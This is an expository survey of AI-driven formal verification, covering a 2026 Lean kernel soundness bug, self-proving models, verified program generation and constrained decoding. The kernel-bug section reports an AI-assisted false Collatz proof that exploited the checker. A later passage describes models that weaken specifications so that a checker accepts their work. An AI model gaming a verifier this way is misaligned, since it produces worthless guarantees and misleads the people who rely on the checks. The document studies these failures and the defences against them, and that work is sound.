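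Comparator can't make up for a badly designed task. Suppose a user wants to know whether a conjecture is true, and asks for a statement, hoping for "true" or "false", and a proof that the statement is equivalent to the conjecture. A solver can submit the conjecture itself, with a trivial proof that it is equivalent to itself, and Comparator will accept it.

### The Lean kernel bug of 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof contained no placeholders, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel for Lean, accepted it even though it was invalid.

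*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how a bug in Lean's kernel made every theorem provable. Lean users can define types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by building an auxiliary type. The outer type, which is the list in this example, can take parameters. If none of the outer type's fields mentioned a parameter, the kernel dropped the expression that the user supplied for it at this stage and never checked it. A proof could therefore use an expression that broke the rules to derive "False", a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows.

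The other safeguards didn't help. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, a security notice about the bug, points out that the proof of False used no axioms, so the list of axioms showed nothing wrong. Lean's July 2026 release notes say that the exploit worked even with Comparator.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour later. De Moura describes the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger it, because the part of Lean that translates users' code would have caught the bad expression, so the proof had to include a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested removing this ability, but de Moura calls the idea misguided. An attacker could still write the compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions without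 help.

Nanoda had a different bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the Lean report. Kumar's proof passed on an older version, which wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel failed to inspect. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

The bug matters more for AI-written proofs than for human ones. Years of use without trouble are good evidence that honest mathematicians won't hit a bug by accident, but much weaker evidence that a system won't find one when it tries huge numbers of proofs and keeps whatever the kernel accepts. If the theorem is false, such a system can succeed only through a bug. In his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura warns that "Reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut." Openwall (2026) reports his comment after the Collatz proof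 that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

AI systems are also good at finding such bugs so that developers can fix them. Patrick Hulin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find another soundness bug, which Lean's developers fixed on 22 July. After the Collatz proof, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel and found several more mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught.

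That result bears on whether second kernels are worth having. Two days after Gopinathan's report, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares storing complete proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that breaks down too, and would rather have kernels do less. The bugs Selsam found are at least a partial answer to Paulson, although Selsam found them by searching for them, not because somebody had relied on a false theorem. With a second kernel, an attacker needs one proof that exploits bugs in both, which is harder to find but still possible, as Kumar's file showed.

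By October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that checks a project with all of them. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. Con-leche therefore can't accept a proof of False unless set theory itself is inconsistent. This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche as a source of error, but the guarantee still depends on the official kernel, which checked the proof, and a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche malfunction. The team therefore also made a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler.

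De Moura writes that the current method for independent checking with external kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

Some bugs mislead users without involving a kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that appeared with check marks in Lean's editor because of a bug in how Lean cuts up text.

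### Models that prove their own answers

The certificates described so far are finished documents. In an *interactive proof*, the checker sends the prover questions and uses random choices to catch false claims.

Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that feel the same, and a friend claims they are different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks the friend whether they have changed places. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, however clever the friend is.

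Interactive proofs can establish claims for which nobody knows a short certificate. As *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts, Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question. This includes showing that no seating plan for three tables exists. But the theorem assumes the prover has unlimited computing power, so a real AI system might not be able to supply the answers.

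Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply the idea to machine learning. A *self-proving model* P receives an input x, gives an output y, and then answers several rounds of questions from a checker V. People design V for one particular task and prove that it has two properties:

- **Completeness:** there is an honest prover that, for every x, always convinces V of the correct answer.
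- **Soundness:** for every x, every incorrect y and every prover, V accepts with probability at most s.

The number s is the *soundness error*, which corresponds to the chance of guessing correctly about the balls by luck. Completeness here requires only that a convincing prover exists, so a particular model may still fail to convince V of a correct answer.

The model's own success rate is its *verifiability*, the probability that V accepts when the inputs come from a distribution μ:

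ver(P) = Pr[V accepts y after questioning P], where x is drawn from μ and y is P's output for x.

A model is *β-self-proving* if this probability is at least β. V accepts an incorrect y with probability at most s, so the model must be correct at least β − s of the time. For example, if β = 96% and s = 1%, the model is correct on at least 95% of inputs from μ.

Soundness holds for every input because it is a property of V, and its proof assumes nothing about the model or μ. Verifiability holds only on average, because training can't make a model succeed on every input. If users move to inputs unlike those in μ, the model may fail nearly every time. V then rejects nearly every time, and its chance of accepting any particular wrong answer is still at most s.

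The bound applies to each attempt separately, so with s = 1%, a prover that submits 100 wrong answers could have a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. Questioning the prover three times with fresh random choices, and accepting only if it passes every time, reduces the error per answer to one in a million. Repetition doesn't help against a programming mistake like the one in Lean's kernel, because the same false proof would pass every time.

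Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such models. In *transcript learning*, the model learns to imitate conversations that ended with V accepting. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model produces its own answers and learns from those V accepts. They see the now common practice of training language models on automatically checkable rewards as an implementation of the second method.

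Papernotes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* describes an experiment on a simple task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The answer can be proved with a short certificate. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and a prover can supply the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the right-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. A checker only has to confirm the equation and check that 6 divides both numbers, and it never accepts a wrong answer. A model trained with an annotated form of transcript learning reached a verifiability of 96%. On the other 4% of inputs it failed to prove its answer, whether or not the answer was right.

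The experiment shows that a model can learn to supply proofs with its answers, but only for a task whose checker is very easy to write. Related work often trains the checker too, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts this with the hand-written checker of self-proving models. A learned checker could cover tasks for which nobody knows how to write V, but someone would then need another way to show that it is sound.

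## AI that writes programs together with proofs

Programs suit spec-based AI better than most other outputs, because their checkers already exist. Researchers spent decades building proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, and tools such as Dafny and Verus, which checks programs in Rust. Few programmers used them, because writing proofs took so long. Langley reports in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that the engineers who verified the operating-system kernel seL4 spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and implementing the kernel. They wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C.

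Langley also explains why language models are well placed to take over this work. Once a theorem is stated correctly, it hardly matters what its proof looks like, as long as it has one. Unlike code that people have to maintain, a proof that only a checker reads can be long, repetitive and ugly.

### The generate-and-check loop

Systems that write verified programs mostly follow the same steps:

1. People write or approve a specification.
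2. A language model writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. The checker accepts them or returns error messages.
4. The model reads the messages, changes the program, the proof or both, and submits them again.

The loop ends when the checker accepts, or when the time or money runs out.

The error messages help more than a failed test, which shows that one input gave a wrong result. Dafny reports the condition it couldn't prove, and Lean displays the statement that still needs a proof and the facts available at that point.

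In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. With a sound checker, a proof that succeeds on the thousandth attempt gives the same guarantee as one that succeeds on the first.

This only works if the specification stays fixed, because weakening it is often the easiest way to satisfy the checker. Bakšys and colleagues enforce this mechanically in ATLAS, their system for producing verified Dafny programs. While the model works on the program, it may add postconditions but not remove any. It also can't change the preconditions, since adding one would let it exclude inputs the program can't handle.

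When the loop runs out of time, it's often unclear why. The program may be wrong, the specification may require something impossible, or the proof may be too hard for the model. Langley describes the "galling experience" of working on a proof for hours and then realising that the statement is false. A model can waste time in the same way, so it makes sense to have it look for a counterexample when it gets stuck.

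### Loop invariants

Much of the difficulty of verifying a program comes from its loops. The following program finds the largest number in a list of n numbers, which it calls s[0] to s[n−1]:

```
m := s[0]
i := 1
while i < n:
    if s[i] > m:  m := s[i]
    i := i + 1
```

Suppose the precondition is that the list isn't empty. The postcondition is that m is at least as large as every number in the list and is one of them.

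An SMT solver can't follow the loop pass by pass, because the proof has to cover lists of every length. It needs a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. This one works:

i ≤ n, and m is at least as large as each of the first i numbers and is one of them.

The solver then has only three things to check:

- **Before the loop:** i is 1 and m is s[0], so m is the largest of the first one numbers.
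- **During a pass:** if m is the largest of the first i numbers, then after the comparison with s[i] it is the largest of the first i + 1. The program then adds 1 to i, so the invariant is true again.
- **After the loop:** the loop stops when i is no longer less than n. Since i ≤ n, i must equal n, so "the first i numbers" are the whole list and the postcondition follows.

To show that the loop stops, it's enough that n − i gets smaller with every pass and never falls below zero.

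The solver can use only the invariant to reason about earlier passes. If a model leaves out "and is one of them", the invariant is still true, but the last check fails because the invariant would allow m to be a million when the largest number in the list is nine. Dafny would then reject a correct program. An invariant can also be too strong. For example, "m is at least as large as every number in the list" is usually false before the loop starts.

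In this example, the invariant is just the postcondition with "the first i numbers" in place of "the list". Invariants are harder to find for a program that sorts a list in place or updates a complicated data structure, because they have to describe a half-finished state and express why the method works. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) lists loop invariants among the annotations that users often have to supply, and notes that most software developers have never learned the logic this requires. Lean users have a similar problem, because they have to find a statement strong enough to prove by induction.

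### Measured progress

*DafnyBench*, an early test by Loughridge et al., gave models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 more than 750 Dafny programs. The models only had to add enough of these annotations for Dafny to verify the programs. The best combination of model and prompt succeeded on 68% of them. Success rates rose when models could retry with Dafny's error messages, and fell for programs that were longer or needed more annotations.

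By September 2025, the best result on this kind of task had risen to 96%, according to Bursuc and colleagues. Their own *vericoding* benchmark was harder, because models had to write the program as well as the proof. The name contrasts with "vibe coding", where people accept code from a model without examining it closely. The benchmark had 12,504 specifications in three languages, and the success rates of ready-made language models differed greatly between them:

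| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

One likely reason is that Dafny's solver fills in many steps that a model has to write out in Lean. The three sets of tasks also differed, so the table isn't a clean comparison of the languages. Adding a description in ordinary English did not significantly change the results.

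Around this time, language models still needed a lot of help with larger proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes the coding agent Claude Code as surprisingly good at such proofs. It could complete many complex steps alone but needed a human "project manager" to guide it. Researchers also began to use more realistic tasks. In *VeruSAGE*, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) took 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust, instead of from programming exercises.

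CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark of 161 problems in Lean, tests whether a system can take a description in English and write the specification, the program and the proof. The language models that its designers tried all struggled to complete the three steps. In 2026, researchers gave the problems to Claude Code, which wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of them and had a high success rate on the whole process. The researchers concluded that such benchmarks no longer distinguish between systems.

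The word "arguably" is there because no program can fully determine whether a formula matches an English description. The problems are also short, so a perfect score wouldn't show whether a system can verify a program with thousands of lines. The best evidence on that now comes from projects that verify software people already use.

### Verified programs as training data

Language models learned to write Python from an enormous amount of public code, but verified code is much scarcer. Bakšys and colleagues note that GitHub has orders of magnitude fewer projects in Dafny than in mainstream languages, and that many of the Dafny projects contain incomplete proofs. The loop can ease this shortage, because every program the checker accepts can become a training example.

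ATLAS starts from about 12,800 programming-contest problems, each with a Python solution and some tests. A language model first writes a specification in Dafny. ATLAS then turns the tests into small theorems to check the specification. For a program that recognises palindromes, one theorem states that the specification accepts the answer "yes" for the word "aba", and another states that it accepts "no" for the same word. The specification may be wrong or too strong if Dafny can't prove the first theorem, and it is certainly too weak if Dafny can prove the second.

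ATLAS then freezes the specification, and the model writes a program with its invariants and other annotations. The program must pass both Dafny's proof check and the original tests. This process produced 2,751 verified programs, but roughly four in five problems yielded no verified program. The success rate on the hardest problems was less than half the rate on the easiest.

Each finished program provides exercises in writing the specification from the English description, writing the program from the specification, and repairing an attempt that Dafny rejected. Bakšys and colleagues combined these exercises with records of intermediate attempts to get about 19,000 training examples, which they used to train Qwen 2.5 Coder, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. On DafnyBench, this training raised the model's score from 32.4% to 56.9%. On DafnySynthesis, where models write verified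 programs from scratch, it solved 65.8% of the problems, compared with 15.8% before.

These are large gains for a small model, but 56.9% is less than the 68% the best model scored when DafnyBench came out. The experiment shows that checked examples are useful for training, but it doesn't show that they are enough to match larger models. The checker also misses some mistakes. If a weak specification gets past the tests, the model learns from a valid proof that doesn't establish the program's intended behavior.

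### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published results from a much larger project, in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*).

The specifications came from existing tests. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by *fuzzing*, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that takes a sequence of bytes and passes it to the library. Fuzzing finds many bugs but cannot try every input. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible eight-byte inputs alone, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 500,000 years.

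The project replaced this sampling with a statement about all inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property was that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. An assertion is a condition in the code that stops the program if it is false. So if a test asserts that decompressing a file restores the original, the proof covers that too. For a test without assertions, the property is only a partial specification, because it doesn't cover whether the library's results are right.

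OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that existing fuzz tests were converted automatically into formal specifications, so nobody had to write a specification for each library by hand. Claude then wrote the proofs in Rocq. A typical compiled program had about 18,000 instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, more than 30 per instruction. The proofs totaled about 180 million lines, a figure that Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) also gives.

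Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of the program. Attempting a proof exposes such bugs because Claude has to show that each write stays inside the buffer, and the proof fails if the code doesn't ensure this. Where Claude had to fix a library to finish the proof, the guarantee covers only the fixed version.

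The proofs cover single-threaded programs, which run one sequence of instructions at a time, in a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, an instruction set much simpler than the ones in most computers. Leip quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with glibc, a different version of the standard C library from the one in the proofs. A compiler produces different instructions for those processors, so the theorems don't apply directly to the copies on most people's computers. They also don't cover applications that use a library in ways the fuzz tests don't. Still, many bugs are in the source code, which is the same for every processor, so fixing them helps everyone who installs the new version.

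As part of the project, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. This specification demands much more than that the code doesn't crash.

### Proofs about Signal's protocol code

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that it had used to verify part of the code behind the messaging app Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced the result, and *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The nine authors work at Google DeepMind and Google.

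One agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance. Other agents then search for proofs without human help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel verifies it against the approved specification. Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that the process took four weeks, that people had to review only about 1% of the code base, and that Signal's staff gave feedback on the method.

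The properties are much more specific to the program than "does not crash". They include:

- *authentication*, meaning that users are really communicating with the person they think they are;
- *handshake secrecy*, meaning that nobody else learns the keys that two users agree on when they start a conversation;
- *forward secrecy*, meaning that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages;
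- *post-compromise security*, meaning that a conversation becomes secret again some time after a theft, because the users' devices keep agreeing on new keys.

Researchers had long proved such properties of protocols on paper or in simplified models. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect these properties to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs rely on about 26,000 more lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a model of AArch64, the instruction set of most smartphones.

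Some of the proofs are *symbolic*. They assume perfect cryptography, for example that nobody can decrypt a message without the key. Such a proof can show that the protocol never gives the key to the wrong person, but it can't rule out that someone will find a way to break the encryption itself. Other proofs in the project are *computational*. These treat the attacker as a program with limited computing time, and aim to show that it could defeat the protocol only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe, but have not proved, to be hard.

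The proofs also cover only part of Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that they cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal, the library that Signal's apps use. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) says they leave out group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation, and side channels, such as an attacker working out a key from how long a calculation takes. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could read its messages even though the theorems would still hold.

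The proofs revealed no new flaws in the parts they covered, but this could be because the specifications were too weak to exclude flawed code. To check, the team reintroduced two bugs that Signal's developers had already fixed, each in a separate copy of the code. Both times the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. This is much better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the copy secure, which might only show that the agents had given up too early. But two known bugs are a small sample, and the test doesn't show whether the specifications would exclude a kind of bug that nobody has thought of.

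### Why prove properties of compiled code?

Both projects dealt with compiled code, while the original seL4 proof covered the kernel's C code. A compiler has to translate C into machine instructions before a processor can run it, and a bug in the compiler can introduce an error into a program whose source code is provably correct.

One solution is to verify the compiler as well. CompCert is a C compiler verified in Rocq, and its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny. But programmers then have to use that compiler. A proof about the compiled program avoids the problem, because the theorem is about the instructions that the processor will run. If the compiler made a harmful mistake, the proof fails. Programmers can also use any language, and can write some of the instructions by hand to make the program faster.

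Proofs about source code can also leave out the supporting code that runs alongside a program. For example, tests of the verified zlib exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime. A proof about the whole compiled program has to include the supporting code.

The gap is even wider when a model proves theorems about its own description of a program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software toolkit, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider the bugs real and the method excellent for finding them, but say that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. The proofs are about the Lean version, and the model may have translated the code wrongly or left something out.

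Leip argues that machine code has a further advantage, because the rules of an instruction set are simpler to model than those of a programming language, so people have less to trust. But the proofs get longer, and the processors most people use are especially hard to deal with. Leip's team at the security firms Zellic and V12 began work on x86 in mid-September 2026 and published its first results at the end of October. Even a simple program was difficult, because glibc runs a complicated start-up routine before the program's own code begins. On x86, this routine executes about ten times as many different instructions as the library in the RISC-V proofs.

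One of the functions it calls, `strcmp`, compares two pieces of text. The version that glibc uses on the team's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the simpler library's version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. Both do the same job, but glibc's is optimised for speed.

The resulting theorem guarantees that if the program reaches its own code, it ends in a way the specification allows. The theorem doesn't rule out a crash during start-up, but it limits what the program may do before then, including what it may print. It also assumes one specific model of processor, and that Linux grants every memory request and nothing outside the program interferes with it.

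### What verified programs cost

Anthropic cites seL4 to show how much less effort verification now takes. The kernel took 20 person-years, and *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that it needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. If the Signal project's nine authors had worked on nothing else for its four weeks, they would have spent less than one person-year, not counting the work of building AlphaProof Code or the cost of running it. But the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger result than showing that a library doesn't crash, so the ratio of the two projects' efforts is not a valid measure of speed-up.

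Checking long proofs also takes computing power, as Buzzard found with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In Langley's limited tests, language models could avoid proofs that make a checker use vast amounts of memory.

Verified programs may also be slower or simpler than the ones they replace. The loop stops at the first program that the checker accepts, and simple programs are easier to prove correct. A model asked to write a verified function that compares two pieces of text is much more likely to succeed with something like the 14-instruction version than the 316-instruction one. Unless the specification limits running time, the checker will accept either. Programmers who need speed can also ask for a fast version with a proof that it always gives the same result as the simple one, but that is more work for the model. The Signal project avoided this problem by verifying existing code without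 changing it, but needed longer proofs.

Proofs also need upkeep. If a programmer changes a function, its proof and any proofs that rely on it may no longer work. The seL4 team used the term "proof engineering" for organising proofs so that such changes cause less work. Langley thinks such organisation may matter much less once a language model can repair the proof or write another one. Proofs about compiled code need repairs more often, because a new version of the compiler can change the instructions even if the source code stays the same. Until someone repairs the proof, the guarantee covers only the old version of the code.

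AI has done least to reduce the work of deciding what to prove. The 26,000 trusted lines in the Signal project are 0.4% of the length of its proofs, but they are three times as long as all of seL4's C code, and a mistake in them could make a theorem worthless without causing any proof to fail. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions.

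## Restricting what a model can output

Constrained decoding blocks each token that would break a formal rule before the model can write it. Without it, a system that checks an output only after generating it can waste a whole attempt because of one missing bracket. Developers use constrained decoding mostly for text that other programs have to read. For example, a language model looking up the weather usually writes the name of a tool and the tool's inputs in JSON, a common text format for data. If it leaves out a quotation mark, the request fails.

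### How constrained decoding works

Suppose the host in the seating example wants the plan in JSON, such as `{"Ann": 1, "Ben": 2}`, with two tables numbered 1 and 2. A program called an engine first turns this format into an *automaton*, a simple machine with a finite number of states and a rule for which state follows after each character. It then repeats four steps for every token:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score.
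2. The automaton, which has followed the text so far, determines which tokens can still lead to a valid output.
3. The engine sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, so that their probability is zero. This is called *masking*.
4. The engine rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and draws a token.

Say the text so far is `{"Ann": ` and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "1", 0.2 to "2" and 0.3 to everything else, such as "near the window". After masking, the probability of "1" is 0.5/0.7, or 71%, and that of "2" is 29%. In general, if p(t) is the model's probability for an allowed token t, masking draws t with probability

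q(t) = p(t)/Z,

where Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. The engine also blocks the token that ends the output until the text is complete.

A finite automaton can't follow brackets nested to any depth, because it would need a separate state for each depth. For nested formats, engines use a parser, which also records the brackets that are still open.

### Tokens and speed

Grammars and language models divide text differently. A grammar's symbols are things like numbers, names and commas, while a model's tokens are pieces of text that are common in its training data. One token can contain the end of one symbol and the start of the next, such as a quotation mark followed by a colon. One symbol can also take several tokens. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a logic language with the operators `bvand`, `bvor` and `bvlshr`. After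 the tokens "b" and "v", only these three are possible, but the parser's state hasn't changed, because it updates only when an operator is complete. The engine therefore has to keep track of partly written symbols as well.

A simpler method would allow only tokens that fit the grammar's symbols exactly. The output would still be valid, but the model would have to build words from token sequences that were rare in its training data. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this mismatch can significantly reduce accuracy.

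Vocabularies often contain more than 100,000 tokens, so testing them all at every step would be slow. *XGrammar* (2024) presents an engine that does most of the testing in advance. For each position in the grammar, it stores which tokens are always valid and which never are. During generation, the engine only has to test the few tokens whose validity depends on context, such as a closing bracket that may not match the last open one.

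This preparation is a problem for AI agents, because each request may come with a different set of tools and therefore a different grammar. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a successor to XGrammar that prepares most parts of a grammar only when it needs them and reuses parts that several grammars share. In their tests, preparation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than a second for the original XGrammar. A rival engine, llguidance, added about 0.25 milliseconds per token with one tool-calling format and more than 1 millisecond with another. With XGrammar-2, complete requests took at most 6% longer than they did without constraints.

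Other set-ups are much slower. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), responses to school-level maths problems took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with constrained decoding. But constraints can save time, because a format often leaves only one possible continuation, such as the name of the next field. The engine in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) writes such text without running the model.

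### What the guarantee covers

If the engine works correctly, every finished output has the required form, regardless of the model or prompt. This is a formal guarantee whose trusted base includes the engine.

The guarantee doesn't cover unfinished outputs. If a model reaches its length limit in the middle of a list, programs can't read the resulting text. An engine can prevent this by allowing only tokens that leave enough room to finish. The engine in *Breaking the Space Barrier* keeps outputs valid under any limit long enough for a valid output.

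The content can still be wrong. Li and colleagues tested four Llama models on requests that required calling a function with the right inputs:

| Model size (parameters) | Valid format, no masking | Correct call, no masking | Correct call, with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 22% | 6% | 33% |
| 3 billion | 41% | 33% | 78% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 59% | 81% |
| 70 billion | 52% | 46% | 86% |

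With masking, the format was valid every time, which was enough for the 3-billion-parameter model to beat the unmasked 70-billion-parameter model. But the smallest model still got two thirds of its calls wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores whether an output fits its schema separately from whether its values are right.

Constrained decoding also works for diffusion language models, which don't have to generate text from left to right. The method in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) always satisfies its constraints. Without it, one model's function-calling accuracy fell from 63.9% to 22.3% when the model sampled tokens at random instead of choosing the most likely ones, largely because more outputs broke the format.

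### How masking distorts a model's choices

Masking can change which valid output a model is most likely to produce. Suppose a model starts its output with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and each start has only one valid ending. The model writes the valid ending 1% of the time after A and always after B. Without masking, about 92% of its valid outputs start with B. Masking forces the valid ending after A, so 90% of valid outputs then start with A.

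Without constraints, the model produces the valid A output with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the valid B output with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. So if we keep only its valid outputs, A makes up 0.009/0.109 of them, or about 8%.

Masking allows both A and B as the first token, because each can lead to a valid output. The model therefore chooses A 90% of the time, and the mask then forces it to write an ending it would almost never have chosen. As a result, the output that starts with A appears 90% of the time instead of 8%.

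Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, found the same effect in a real model. When they asked Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. They then used masking to impose a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1, and the share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%. About half the time the model started with 0, which left 00000 as the only string the grammar allowed.

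To get the right probabilities, the engine would have to multiply the model's probability for each token by the chance that the model, generating without constraints from there, would produce a valid output. In the example, the weights would be 0.9 × 0.01 for A and 0.1 × 1 for B, which again gives A a probability of 8%. Masking treats that chance as 1 for every allowed token. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking gives exactly the right probabilities at a step only if the chance is the same for all allowed tokens.

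They also measured the distortion for small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, using the largest difference between the correct and actual probability of any set of outputs. That difference is 0.82 in the A and B example, and it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for Qwen3-8B on the JSON formats. The correction is hard to calculate for larger formats. Nie and colleagues show that for general grammars it is at least as hard as problems like counting all the valid plans for three tables, which is thought to be even harder than finding one.

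### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is to let the model write freely and discard every invalid output. This gives exactly the right probabilities, and in the example it takes about nine attempts per valid output, but it is impractical for stricter formats. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama model for test scripts for the database SQLite, and only 2 of 500 fitted the grammar. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces the waste by never repeating a beginning already found to be invalid.

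Park and colleagues proposed *grammar-aligned decoding* to get the right probabilities without discarding so much. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removed after each beginning. In the example, after producing the A output once, ASAp has recorded that only 1% of the probability after A was valid, and from then on it chooses A 8% of the time. Real formats have far more possible beginnings, and according to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, ASAp can need thousands of outputs before it starts to approach the right probabilities.

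Their own method produces a masked output, then repeatedly generates an alternative and decides at random whether to switch to it. The chance of switching depends on the model's probabilities for the two outputs. In the example, it would always accept a switch from A to B but accept one from B to A only 1% of the time. If every alternative is generated from scratch, the share of A outputs falls from 90% to 34% after ten steps and to 9% after about 40. Every intermediate output is valid, so users can stop at any step.

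Ten steps were enough to help with fuzzing, where varied inputs matter more than a single good one. A fuzzer tested 33.7% of the branches in SQLite's code when it started from inputs generated this way, compared with 28.3% for inputs from ordinary masking.

Other methods do the heavy computation in advance. Özgü and colleagues trained a small model for each grammar that uses the parser's state to estimate the chance of a valid ending. This model needed 1,000 unconstrained outputs as training data. The resulting probabilities were four to five times closer to the right ones than with masking, as measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two distributions differ. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself to compensate for the mask. On two tasks it scored better than methods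 that generate ten candidates for each answer.

These methods make it more likely that a valid output is also a good one. They don't change the guarantee, because ordinary masking already ensures that finished outputs are valid.

### Do format constraints harm reasoning?

Researchers disagree about whether requiring a format makes models worse at solving problems, partly because they use "format constraint" to mean different things. It can mean, for example, asking for JSON in the prompt, enforcing it by masking, or both.

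In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked models for JSON in the prompt. On hard maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 89% right with or without JSON, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with it. The schema was demanding, with fields such as the known values and a check of each step. When Fan asked Haiku for the same information in ordinary prose, it scored 80.7%, so most of the loss came from the format rather than the longer instructions. Much of the loss occurred because Haiku ran out of tokens before finishing. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 also did worse with JSON on harder problems, dropping from 96.2% to 91.0% on questions from AIME, a competition for high-school students, a difference of seven questions out of 133.

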